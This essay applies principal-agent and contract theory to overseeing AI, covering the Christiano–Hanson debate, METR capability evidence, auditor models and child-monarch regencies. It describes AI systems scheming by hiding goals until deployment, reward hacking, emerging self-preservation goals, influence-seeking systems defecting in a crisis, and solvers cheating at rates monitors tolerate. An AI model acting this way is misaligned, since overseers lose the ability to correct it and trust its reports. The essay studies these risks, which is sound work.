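# How human institutions constrain people who outmatch their overseers, and whether this carries over to AI

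## Overseers, agents and the gap between them

A principal is a person or body on whose behalf someone else acts, and the agent is whoever does the acting, whether a human, an organisation or an AI system. When a homeowner hires a builder, the homeowner is the principal and the builder is the agent. The principal–agent problem is the difficulty of getting the agent to act in the principal's interest. It arises wherever one party delegates work or power to another, as employers do to employees, shareholders to managers, and citizens to the representatives they elect.

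An overseer is whoever checks the agent and can correct it. The homeowner may do this herself by visiting the site each evening, or a building inspector may do it on her behalf. An inspector who could look at the wiring but could not order the builder to replace it would not be an overseer.

### What the principal cannot see

Information asymmetry means that the agent knows things about its actions or its task that the principal does not. Economists divide it into two main kinds. In hidden action, also called moral hazard, the principal cannot observe whether the agent's conduct serves her, as when a shop owner at home in bed does not know whether the night guard is awake. In hidden information, the agent knows a relevant fact that the principal does not, as when a mechanic knows whether a driver's gearbox really needs replacing. Often the hidden fact is the agent's own quality, which economists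 call adverse selection. Parents face this when they hire a babysitter they have met once. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) lists a further difficulty, non-verifiability, in which both sides can see what happened but neither can prove it to a court or a regulator. A homeowner and her builder may both know that the plastering is poor, but their contract asks only for "a good finish".

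In the economic model, conflicting interests alone do no harm. If the principal sees everything the agent sees, she can in theory write a contract that makes faithful work the agent's best choice. LaCroix points out that even an agent with exactly the principal's incentives can do what she does not want if the two have different information. This is why so many institutions, such as audits, inspections and duties to report, increase what the overseer can find out and leave the agent's motives alone.

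Agency rent is one of two measures of the cost of delegation. It is what an agent gains beyond the pay needed to get the work done, because the principal cannot fully observe or replace the agent. Suppose £15 an hour would be enough to hire a night guard, but the shop owner pays £18 so that the guard has something to lose if she catches him asleep. The extra £3 is agency rent. So is the extra £100 a heating engineer charges because nobody else understands the building's old boiler.

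Agency loss is the difference between what the principal gets and what a perfectly faithful agent would have delivered. Suppose an estate agent on a 1.5% commission could sell a house for £290,000 today or for £300,000 after another month of viewings. Waiting would bring the agent £150 more and the seller £9,850 more. An agent who thinks a month's work is worth more than £150 will recommend the first offer, and a seller who does not know the market will take it.

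An agent's rent can be much smaller than the principal's loss. In this example, the agent saves a month's effort and the seller loses nearly £10,000. A modest agency rent therefore doesn't prove that the principal is safe.

### Five ways to outmatch an overseer

The capability gap is the agent's advantage over the overseer. It has at least five parts, which call for different remedies, though people often speak of it as one quantity.

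An advantage in information is the easiest to reduce, at least in principle, because the agent can hand the information over, as a company does when it opens its books. An advantage in skill is harder to reduce. Even a patient who has every scan and every page of the surgeon's notes cannot tell a good operation from a mediocre one. To judge skill, the overseer generally needs help from someone else who has it.

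Force is the ability to coerce the overseer. It matters because most other safeguards ultimately depend on somebody carrying out an order. A government can dismiss a disobedient general, but the dismissal has no effect if the troops still follow the general. Speed is the ability to act before the overseer can respond. A bank trader may lose money faster than the risk department can discover the losses, and an accurate report the next day does not recover the money.

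General intelligence here means an advantage in reasoning and planning across nearly all subjects, including the overseer's own methods. The gap between healthy adults is modest. A brilliant executive may be much better than the board at finance but no better at reading people. An everyday example of a large gap is the one between an adult and a small child. The adult can usually foresee what the child will check and prepare an answer.

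The human cases spread unevenly over these five. In the models of contract theory, the branch of economics that studies such arrangements, the hired manager's advantage is mostly information. The concrete cases look like this:

| Case | Overseer | Agent | Where the agent is far ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child monarchs | Councils, nobles or parliaments acting for the child | The regent | Against the child: information, skill, force and general intelligence. Against the council: much less |
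| United States armed forces | President, Congress and civilian officials | The military | Force, with skill and information in military matters |
| Soldiers who seize power | Civilian governments | The army, or part of it | Force, and speed during the hours of a coup |
| Spy agencies | Legislators and judges | The agency | Information |
| Doctors | Patients, and the bodies that license doctors | The doctor | Skill and information against the patient, little against the licensing body |
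| Enron and OpenAI | Directors and auditors | Executives | Information |
| Boeing 737 MAX | The aviation regulator | The manufacturer | Information and skill |
| AI agents in 2026 | The developers' staff | AI systems | Speed, and skill at some tasks |

In every human case, the overseer roughly matches the agent in at least one of the five dimensions. The child monarch comes closest to an exception, since a regent outmatches a six-year-old in almost everything, but the regent's real overseers are other adults, and the child grows up. An army has overwhelming force, but its generals are no cleverer than the ministers they answer to. A surgeon may have superb skill but has no force.

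### The claim that human precedents carry over

Voters control armies that could depose the government they elected, patients trust their lives to doctors they cannot judge, and shareholders employ managers they cannot watch. One argument holds that because people already control those who know more than they do or could overpower them, they may also be able to control a superhuman AI agent, meaning an AI system that acts on its own over long tasks and outperforms the best humans across most fields. This argument assumes that the weaker party in the human cases really did control a much stronger one, and that whatever gave it control would also work on an AI system. The first assumption can be checked against history, but the second needs more than historical evidence, because an institution that depends on the agent's fear of prison, for example, carries over only to agents that prison can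 threaten.

The economist Robin Hanson has defended a version of the claim from the economics of agency, and the view that AI is a normal technology which existing institutions can absorb is similarly optimistic. *Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) describes the mechanism most plainly. It argues that institutions change the consequences of selfish behaviour while leaving people as selfish as before. Property rights make theft less attractive than trade, and a good contract gives people more reason to keep it than to break it. The paper proposes to build AI systems on the same principle, so that nobody has to make their components "want" to be aligned. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that AI agents with mistaken goals and private information are structurally equivalent to the agents of economic theory, and that this helps to explain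 why some of them scheme, or covertly pursue goals against the wishes of those who deployed them.

Cases with the same structure can still differ in how far the agent outmatches the overseer. A contract that works on an employee who knows somewhat more than the employer may fail on one who can foresee every clause. Sources also disagree about where the agent's goals come from. According to LaCroix, a human agent brings its own values, whereas an AI system has only the objectives that people program into it, and conflict arises because nobody can specify those completely. However, *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* reports that custom training rewards have not stopped self-preservation goals from emerging. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) warns that institutions that make a group of AI agents perform better do not necessarily direct that performance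 to desirable ends, so humans must keep authority over the goals and the acceptable risks.

### What AI agents can do in late 2026

Current AI agents are much better than most people at some tasks and worse at others. The best-known measure is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that METR predicts an AI agent will complete with a given reliability. At the 50% horizon, the agent is predicted to succeed half the time.

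METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing figures from The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The models did much worse on tasks that depend on judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

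AI laboratories increasingly use their AI systems to develop the next ones. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had an automated "research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge the results and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. In a November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), the company measured how coding agents speed up its research and where their performance remains uneven. By Faisal's account, OpenAI admits that its data show the same weakness in judgement-heavy work that METR found.

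The strongest outside evidence concerns Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. METR examined the company's research for 11 weeks, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises the findings. Since October 2025, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen an estimated 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and METR attributes most of the acceleration by October 2026 to AI. Human researchers still control the process.

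Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. In a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions as a way to avoid giving competitors a roadmap. He also noted METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

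People have drawn opposite conclusions from this evidence. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors without human help, less than a year away. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds that AI can handle only far shorter tasks in the laboratories' daily work than on benchmarks. He estimates that the tasks it completes with 80% reliability are about nine minutes long at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure upwards for ambiguous assignments and faulty tools. On METR's benchmark, Claude Mythos Preview had reached four hours at the same reliability early in the year.

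Part of the discrepancy comes from measurement. Benchmarks favour tasks with answers that a computer can check, and METR measures a task's length by how long it takes generally skilled people, though a specialist would often be much quicker. The deeper disagreement is about the rate of growth. Seven doublings would make up a hundredfold shortfall, which would take about two years at METR's pace. Naam denies that real work follows that pace, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implies. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. METR, however, is confident that faster scaling of training compute was not the cause.

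General superhuman ability is still a forecast, and experts disagree about when it will arrive and whether present methods lead to it. Completing a week-long software task is impressive, but it is little evidence of skill at politics or deception. The claim about human precedents, however, is about systems that may come later, and an institution meant to constrain them would have to exist before they do.

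### Three questions for every case

The size of the gap between overseer and agent depends on the dimension measured and the two parties compared. A patient cannot judge a surgeon's skill, but a panel of other surgeons can. If the principal could call on such a panel, the relevant gap was between the agent and the panel.

When an agent behaves well, the reason may be the threat of a sanction, meaning a penalty the overseer can impose, such as dismissal, loss of licence, a fine or prison. It may also be the presence of a rival expert, someone of comparable skill with a reason to expose the agent's failings. Or the agent may be acting out of habit, loyalty or professional pride, in which case the formal overseer deserves less credit than it usually gets.

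A single famous success or scandal proves little unless we know roughly how many similar arrangements there were and how many failed. The severity of the failures also matters, since a country can survive a thousand padded invoices more easily than one coup. The record of failures is least reliable where the gap between overseer and agent is widest, because an overseer who cannot judge the work will also miss some of the agent's failures.

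## A hired manager nobody can watch

Contract theory is the study of how a principal can use pay to steer an agent whose work she cannot see. Robin Hanson's optimism about AI draws on it, because its models usually have an agent who reasons flawlessly and a principal who still loses only a modest amount. An example with round numbers shows where that loss comes from and which assumptions keep it small.

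### One project and one bonus

An owner hires a manager to run a project that is worth 100 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. If the manager coasts, the project succeeds half the time. Hard work raises the chance to 0.8, but he would want at least 6 to make the effort. He has no savings to forfeit and no better job offer. Both of them care only about their average earnings, so neither minds risk.

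This is a version of the hidden-action model, which the economists Bengt Holmström (1979) and Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart (1983) developed. As *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026) explains, the principal first commits to a contract, and the agent then picks the action that is best for him. The principal never sees the action, so she can tie payments only to outcomes.

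If the owner could see how hard the manager works, she would pay him 6 for hard work and nothing for coasting. On average, she would net 80 − 6 = 74 if he worked hard and only 50 if he coasted, so she would do better to pay for hard work.

When the owner cannot see the manager's effort, a flat wage of 6 fails because he can take the money and coast. She offers a bonus B for success instead. Hard work then brings him 0.8B − 6 on average, while coasting brings him 0.5B. He works hard only if 0.8B − 6 is at least 0.5B, so the bonus must be at least 20. She pays that bonus 80% of the time, at an average cost of 16, which leaves her with 64. Of that cost, 6 covers his effort and 10 is agency rent.

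The manager earns this rent because he has no savings. If he had savings of 10, the owner could charge him 10 for the job and the rent would vanish. Competition for the job doesn't remove the rent as long as the other candidates are equally poor, because a rival who offered to do it for a bonus of 10 would slack off once hired.

Suppose the owner hires a monitor who catches a coasting manager half the time and cancels his bonus. Coasting then pays only when the project succeeds anyway and the monitor misses it, so it brings the manager 0.25B on average. A bonus of about 10.9 is now enough to make him work, and his rent falls to about 2.7. The owner nets about 71.3 before she pays the monitor. The monitor therefore recovers almost three-quarters of the loss even though he misses half the coasting, provided he never accuses a manager who worked.

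All this holds only if the owner has thought of everything the manager might do. Suppose the manager can abandon the project and, at a cost of 1, produce something that looks exactly like success but is worth nothing. Under the original bonus of 20, faking earns him 19 for certain, compared with 10 for honest work, so he fakes and the owner loses 20.

The manager's rent has risen from 10 to 19, while his employer's agency loss, measured against the 74 that a faithful manager would have delivered, has risen from 10 to 94. The monitor would not prevent this loss, even if he were as good at spotting fakes as at spotting idleness. With a bonus of 10.9 and a 50% chance of losing it, the manager would still earn about 4.5 by faking, compared with 2.7 by working honestly.

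An owner who knew about the trick would offer no bonus and let the manager coast. A bonus for apparent success, whatever its size, could not make honest work his best choice, because faking success is easier than working for it and earns the bonus every time. She would net 50, which is 70 more than an owner who didn't know about the trick.

| Situation | Bonus | Manager's rent | Owner's average net |
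|---|---|---|---|
| Owner sees effort | None (flat pay of 6) | 0 | 74 |
| Effort hidden | 20 | 10 | 64 |
| Monitor catches coasting half the time | About 10.9 | About 2.7 | About 71.3, before the monitor's pay |
| Manager can fake success, owner unaware | 20 | 19 | −20 |
| Manager can fake success, owner aware | None | 0 | 50 |

### Measuring the work

Holmström's 1979 paper, *Moral Hazard and Observability*, shows that an agent's pay should depend on any signal that carries information about the agent's effort beyond what the outcome reveals.

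Suppose the project generates an interim report that is favourable 90% of the time when the manager works and 50% of the time when he coasts, whatever the final result. If the owner pays only when the report is favourable and the project succeeds, a bonus of about 12.8 is enough, and the rent falls from 10 to about 3.2. Tying the bonus to success and a coin toss would leave the rent at 10, because the manager would collect the bonus half as often and it would have to rise to 40. A manager who disliked risk would also demand extra pay for the gamble. By the same reasoning, the owner should compare her firm's results with its rivals' that year, because success in a boom that lifted every firm is weak evidence that her own manager worked.

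Rewarding performance on an accurate measure can still do harm. Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that when a principal can measure only some of an agent's tasks, a bonus for those tasks draws effort away from the rest. Teachers paid by test results, for example, have reason to drill for the test and neglect their students' curiosity or clear thinking. When the neglected work matters enough, the best contract may be a flat salary, even if part of the job can be measured accurately.

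AI developers face a similar problem when they write down a goal. In an example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), an AI agent told to "resolve tickets quickly" closes them unresolved. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) recounts that in 2019 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield treated the reward that trains an AI system as a contract. They attributed reward hacking, in which a system scores well by means its designers never wanted, to what the contract leaves out.

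### Asking an expert, or giving him a free hand

Some principals cannot tie pay to anything useful and can only ask the agent for advice. In 1982, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much an expert with a stake in the decision can credibly tell them.

In a simple example, a board must fund a project whose cost is equally likely to be any figure from nothing to £1 million. Only the engineer knows the true cost, and he always wants £100,000 more than the project needs. He would inflate his figures if the board believed them, and inflate them further if it discounted them, so the board can't learn the exact cost from him. He can credibly tell it only whether the cost is above or below £300,000, and the board then grants £650,000 if it is above or £150,000 if it is below. When the true cost is exactly £300,000, he would like £400,000, which is equally far from both grants, so he gains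 nothing by lying. If he wanted at least £250,000 more than the project needs, he could credibly tell the board nothing about the cost.

The board can do better by letting the engineer choose the sum himself, up to a limit. Holmström also began the study of optimal delegation, which is about how a principal should restrict an agent's choices when she cannot use pay as an incentive. Here the best limit is £900,000. The engineer will usually overspend by £100,000, and the average error is £90,000, compared with £145,000 when the board relies on his advice. The limit should tighten as his interests move away from the board's. If he wanted an extra £500,000, the best limit would be £500,000, which is what the board would have granted without consulting him.

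An expert with a small bias is thus worth trusting with a decision, even though he will abuse the trust a little. But the board needs to know roughly how biased he is, and he must be unable to exceed the limit. For sums below the limit, the board keeps only formal authority, the legal right to decide, while the engineer has real authority, effective control over the decision.

### Christiano's scenario and Hanson's reply

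The dispute over whether these models apply to advanced AI began with *What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. It describes two gradual failures and rejects the usual picture of a single malicious system that takes its creators by surprise.

One resembles the problem of the teacher and the test. Machine learning makes it much easier to pursue goals that people can measure over short periods, such as reducing reported crime, than goals they can't, such as preventing crime. People can correct the measures for a while, but eventually the systems become too complicated for human reasoning to follow. By then, investors appear to get results and police forces appear to keep order, but nobody can tell how far this is from the truth. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes an economic version, in which checking AI work is so expensive that agents pursue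 measurable stand-ins for what people want. Total output rises even though part of it is worthless, so people don't get the usual warning of falling output.

The other failure starts in training, where a system that seeks influence for itself will do well because performing well is a good way to gain influence. Christiano does not know how often training would produce such systems, but he finds it very plausible that it would by default. They would make themselves useful while people could still correct them. During a war or other crisis, many might stop cooperating at about the same time, and people might be unable to recover. He adds that any attempt to weed them out depends on the overseer knowing more than they do.

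Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019) that this doesn't fit what economists know about agency. He expects agency losses to grow roughly in line with the work an agent does. If AI systems do twice as much, people may lose twice as much to rents and failures, but they still come out ahead. For Christiano to be right, as Hanson reads him, the losses would have to outgrow the gains until people were worse off than before.

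Hanson lists conditions that economists have found make agents harder to control, including hidden information and actions, noisy outcomes, impatience, risk aversion, agents who are hard to replace and agents who can coordinate with one another. Greater intelligence is not on the list. Most of the models assume perfectly rational agents and still find limited losses. He doubts that even a child ruler would do better with stupider advisers, and concludes that those who think AI is radically different bear the burden of argument.

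The worked example partly supports him. The manager already reasons perfectly and can only work or coast, so a genius offered the same bonus would make the same choice. This also limits what the model can show, because in reality a cleverer manager might think of a third option, faking.

In the comments, Christiano objected that the models make the principal perfectly rational too. He argued that an economist would represent a gap in intelligence by giving the smarter party more information, which would lead to the usual costs of hidden information. Hanson answered that only particular kinds of information cause trouble, such as information about the agent's ability and effort, and that he saw no reason why smarter agents should have much more of it. He added that some models do pair an imperfectly rational principal with a perfectly rational agent, and that they show no huge increase in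 rents.

A reader asked Hanson which models he meant. Hanson gave a literature search and three papers, but the reader reported that in all three the agent was either less rational than the principal or equally limited. Judging by this exchange, Hanson's strongest claim has no evidence to support it.

### Principals who reason less well than their agents

Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, report that they searched extensively for models in which the principal is less rational than the agent, including by talking to several contract theorists, and found only two papers. The economist Takuro Yamashita told them that the questions economists ask rarely call for such a model. Studies of imperfect reasoning typically concern an individual who makes mistakes when dealing with a more capable firm, and the firm is the principal.

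It follows that economists have hardly studied smart agents with weak principals, so their failure to find a problem is weak evidence that none exists. However, a reader pointed out that Carlier and Davidson did not explain the search behind their count.

They also call the models brittle, meaning that small changes in the assumptions can reverse the conclusions. They cite the textbook *Contract Theory*, which concedes that economists have very few general results about the best form of contract. Hanson dismissed this as a stock complaint that could be made against any theory in any field. He also protested that he had never called the literature strong evidence against high rents, and had claimed only that the burden of argument lay with the other side. His first reply is partly fair, since every model simplifies and many are still useful. But an economist who applies a model to a new case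 normally checks whether its assumptions still hold, and a central one fails when the principal is less capable than the agent.

Part of the disagreement was a misunderstanding. When Carlier and Davidson asked, Christiano said his scenario does not require enormous rents. He expects AI systems to collect ordinary rents and use them to grow rich and influential. In his scenario, the harm comes later, when people have lost their share of control over the future or face a conflict with a powerful rival. Contract theory does not cover that stage. Carlier and Davidson observe that if an employee spends his wages on a gun and shoots his employer, the loss does not count as agency rent.

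Ordinary rents then matter a great deal because they determine how rich the AI systems become. Carlier and Davidson expect complex and opaque tasks to raise these rents. Competition might lower them, because copying an AI system is far easier than training another skilled worker. Another reader, Wei Dai, challenged the idea that poor monitoring produces rents at all, because competition among agents should eliminate them. Carlier and Davidson then softened their claim that agents will earn rents, saying only that they could.

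In the worked example, hidden effort produces a rent because the manager has nothing to forfeit. Whether an AI system would earn a rent therefore depends on whether it has something the owner can take away. Carlier and Davidson suggest that computing power could take the place of wages.

The researcher Ben Garfinkel has remarked that life has kept improving since the industrial revolution, even as people have relied on more measurable stand-ins and pushed them harder. This record favours the optimists, but Christiano's scenario also allows for a long period in which people really do get richer, so continued growth does not rule it out.

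### Actions nobody thought of

An older worry about AI, associated with the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, is that a single system rapidly becomes far more capable than anyone else and pursues a badly specified goal. Carlier and Davidson retell an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which people ask a machine to stop the oceans from turning acidic. It invents a catalyst that works, but the reaction uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere and everyone suffocates.

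The owner in the worked example makes the same kind of mistake when she pays for apparent success without having considered that it could be faked. Contract theorists call this unawareness. The vast majority of their models exclude it by assuming that the principal knows every action open to the agent. The microeconomist Daniel Garrett told Carlier and Davidson that anyone can easily write a model in which a principal rewards an outcome and unknowingly pays for a disaster. Economists see little point in writing such models because the conclusion follows so directly. Garrett warned against reading the literature as proof that such disasters cannot happen.

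The losses stay modest largely because of the assumption. One commenter on Hanson's post noted that a rational principal who understands her options can always decline to delegate, so having an agent available never leaves her worse off. The owner who knows about fakery still nets 50, and only the owner who doesn't know loses money.

Adding unawareness to the models would not settle whether the danger is real. Whoever builds the model has to specify which actions the agent can take and which of those the principal has missed, and that is what people disagree about. The AI scientist Yann LeCun, for instance, thinks that simple terms in an AI system's objective would prevent harmful actions, but no agency model could show whether those terms covered every harmful action.

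Hanson answered that ordinary life is full of principals who have not thought of everything. If this caused large losses that the standard models miss, he argued, economists would have had good reason to build better models. He also rejected the complaint that such models yield only obvious conclusions, since supply and demand models do too and are still useful. Carlier replied that the Bostrom and Yudkowsky scenario involves unawareness on a different scale. He conceded that this departure from past experience counts against the scenario, but thought the departure would follow fairly naturally if machine intelligence suddenly leapt ahead.

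Hanson is right that owners survive despite their ignorance. This is partly because other owners have already been cheated in the same ways. Auditors check for fake invoices because earlier managers faked them, and people survived each of those frauds to learn from it. This protection weakens when an agent can find tricks that no human has tried, and it fails if the first such trick leaves nobody to learn from it.

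### Contracts that nobody can enforce

Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, challenged a different assumption in Hanson's argument, that institutions or rivals can stop an AI system from abusing its position. Armstrong does not think people can count on having them. Armstrong (2019), in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...*, observes that economists mostly study agents under strong institutions, which punish them if they go too far, whereas in politics agents have often overthrown the rulers they served. Hanson replied that a few betrayals, however dramatic, do not show that agency problems are worse on average when agents are smarter.

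The textbook that Carlier and Davidson quote explicitly assumes a well-functioning legal system in which a court enforces every lawful contract perfectly. Work on optimal delegation makes a similar assumption. Carlier and Davidson compare restricting an agent's choices to "boxing" an AI system, or confining it to approved actions, and note that the theory assumes the confinement will work.

They do not think enforcement is the decisive weakness in Hanson's case. If people could not enforce contracts with AI systems, they argue, people would soon notice and stop using them. A commenter pointed out two problems with this argument. People might not notice in time if a system behaved well until it was too powerful to stop. Or they might notice but keep using the systems, because the benefits outweighed the losses they had seen so far.

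Another commenter thought that enforcement was a false problem, because people will mostly direct AI systems by shaping their motives, and a system needs no court to make it follow its own motives. On that view the "contract" always binds, but the result depends on whether training produced the motives people wanted. The owner would no longer have to police a bonus, but she would have to know her manager's character.

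*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2025) models an AI system that gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc that people own, which it can buy or steal. After a theft, people can accept the loss or spend resources to recover the zinc and punish the system. The system would most like to steal without being punished, but it would rather trade than be punished. It therefore trades whenever people would actually punish a theft, which they will do if they lose less by punishing it than by accepting it.

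Thompson then removes the threat of punishment and asks what else might restrain the system. If several superintelligent systems compete for human output, people can leave the greediest one. A patient monopolist that nobody can escape still has a reason to keep people productive, because it can take more from them over time. Even a system with no lasting stake in humanity cannot steal goods that do not exist yet, so if people threaten to produce only enough to survive, it may do better to pay them in advance. In this analysis, the worst outcome can occur only if people have no credible sanction and no escape, and the system disregards the future.

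These restraints protect people only while the system wants something people can make more cheaply than it can. Carlier and Davidson doubted that an AI system beyond the reach of the police and the army would gain much from repeated cooperation with humans, since it could copy itself to do the work, coerce people or deal with other AI systems. If they are right, threatening to stop work would do little to restrain it. Thompson's results are still useful because they replace the vague question of whether a superintelligence would be dangerous with the more precise one of what it would need from people and for how long.

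### Contracts written for AI systems

By 2024, computer scientists were applying contract theory to language models. In much of this work the agent is a company that sells access to AI. A customer who pays for an expensive model may secretly receive answers from a cheap one, much as the owner may pay for effort and get idleness. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) finds that when the customer can afford an inspection that reveals which model the provider used, the hidden-action problem disappears and the provider's rent falls to zero. Larger test suites also reduce the provider's gains. This agrees with the worked example, where a monitor who never missed would remove the rent, but the agent here is a human firm with its own money, not an AI.

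*Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) lets the agent choose a model and how much effort to spend on a task, for instance by limiting how much text the model may generate. The principal pays a fixed share of the value produced. In one experiment, a learning algorithm in the role of the principal tried 21 possible shares over 3,000 rounds, using mathematics problems and two small Llama models from Meta. It settled on a share close to the one the theory predicted. However, the experimenters had already trained the agent to respond to contracts in its own best interest, so the result shows that a principal can find the right contract for an agent that behaves as the theory assumes.

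Other work instead relaxes the assumption that the agent is perfectly rational. *Contract Design Under Approximate Best Responses* (2025) considers agents who may choose an action slightly worse for them than their best, and protects the principal against the most harmful such choice. In the worked example, a bonus of exactly 20 leaves the manager indifferent between working and coasting, so even slight carelessness could lead him to coast. If he might ignore a difference of up to 1.5, the owner needs to offer a bonus of 25, and her net falls from 64 to 60.

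*Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026) studies an agent with mistaken beliefs about how the world works. A manager who wrongly thought that effort raised the chance of success to only 0.7 would demand a bonus of 30. In the paper, the principal knows the truth and learns the agent's beliefs by offering it different contracts. With a superhuman agent, the principal is more likely to be the mistaken one.

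The worked example assumed that the monitor would do his job, but in practice he responds to incentives too. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) models a solver that produces answers and an auditor that decides whether to check them, and finds that a larger penalty for the solver makes the auditor check less often. In the model, how often the solver behaves well depends only on what the auditor stands to gain or lose.

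To see why, suppose that the auditor loses 2 by checking an answer and gains 10 by catching a bad one. The auditor benefits from checking only if more than one answer in five is bad, so the solver can cheat up to that rate before the auditor starts to check everything. Suppose too that the solver gains 5 by cheating undetected. With a penalty of 5, the auditor checks half the time, and with a penalty of 20 only a fifth of the time, but the solver cheats on one answer in five either way. Economists have debated whether this "paradox of penalties" survives when the game is repeated or has more players, but it gives the principal a reason to consider the auditor's motives as well as the agent's. The paper cites one remedy, which is to test the auditor occasionally with planted violations.

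Researchers disagree about whether an AI system can have motives that contracts can influence. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* holds that incentive pay, the standard remedy for wayward managers, "has no purchase" on an artificial agent. But experiments reviewed in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) indicate that language models do change their behaviour in response to contracts and to how much others can observe. Phelps and Ranson found in 2023 that both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sometimes overrode the wishes of the person they were shopping for. GPT-3.5 adjusted its behaviour when the information available to each side changed, while GPT-4 kept more rigidly to what its training had instilled. Both models are long out of date, and a shopping task is a mild test of loyalty.

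It is also unclear what would count as a contract with an AI system. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* suggests treating public deployment as the moment of hiring. A system that hides bad intentions until its release is then like a job applicant who conceals his character, and one that withholds information afterwards is like an employee who shirks. The comparison identifies what an overseer should check at each stage, but it does not identify a bonus the system would want. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) argues that a contract is an incentive only if the agent's way of choosing actions can respond to it, and that developers should test this in each system before they rely on it.

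## Child monarchs and their regents

A regent governs in place of a monarch who is too young, too ill or too far away to rule. When the monarch is a small child, the regent is more capable in every respect, so regencies are the closest human precedent for a capable agent with a helpless principal. They were fairly common. Between 500 and 1500, nearly 100 rulers in Europe and Byzantium came to the throne before turning 15, according to the historian Emily Joan Ward's History Today article *Minor Monarchs*.

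### Two imagined children

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Hanson pictures a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs agents to manage a fortune or a kingdom. He finds it far from obvious that the child would do worse on average by choosing a cleverer agent, or if all the candidates became cleverer. He finds it even less obvious that the most capable agents would leave the child as badly off as possible, and he suspects the opposite.

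Christiano answered that the child does lose if the king next door gets much cleverer advisers. To keep up, the child has to defer to his own advisers on matters he does not understand, and he gradually gives up influence to them.

In *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (2021), Ajeya Cotra imagines an eight-year-old who inherits a $1 trillion company and has no adult he can trust. He must hire someone to run the company, invest his money and make the decisions a parent would, such as where he goes to school. He has no résumés or references, so he must choose using interviews and trials he designs himself. Cotra meant the hiring as an analogy for training AI systems. She divides the applicants into saints, who care about his long-term interests; sycophants, who do whatever pleases him now or satisfies the letter of his instructions; and schemers, who want the company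 for their own purposes.

The child could ask each applicant for a plan and choose the one that makes most sense to him, but a bad plan may sound good to an eight-year-old, and a schemer will drop his plan once he has the job. If the child chooses the applicant who decides as he would, then either the company is run on an eight-year-old's judgement or the applicant is pretending. A trial period would let him compare only how happy he felt and how much money seemed to be in the bank, and sycophants and schemers would both make sure that he felt happy and the balance looked high. By the time he is old enough to see his mistake, he may have neither the money nor the power to correct it.

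Hanson and Cotra could both be right, because they ask different questions. Hanson asks whether an able adviser is better for the child on average, while Cotra asks whether the child can tell which able adviser is loyal. A more able adviser can do more good if loyal and more harm if disloyal, so the result depends on how many are disloyal and whether anyone stops them. The child in Cotra's story has nobody to stop them because Cotra left out every trustworthy adult. Real child monarchs had adults around them and seldom chose their own regents. Dying fathers, councils and bishops chose the regents, often after knowing the candidates for decades.

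### A faithful regent and two usurpers

When King John of England died in October 1216, rebel barons and a French prince, Louis, held London and much of the south-east. John's heir, Henry III, was nine. His supporters chose William Marshal, a soldier of about seventy, as guardian of both king and kingdom. Marshal's government reissued Magna Carta within weeks to win back the rebels, and in 1217 he led the army that beat Louis's forces at Lincoln.

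Marshal died in 1219, when Henry was only eleven, so other men had to complete the return of power. On his deathbed he refused to leave Henry with Peter des Roches, the bishop of Winchester, who had been looking after the boy, and entrusted him to the pope's representative instead. Des Roches and the chief minister, Hubert de Burgh, then competed for control of the government for years. De Burgh became an earl in 1227, which one could call his agency rent, but Henry took full power that same year.

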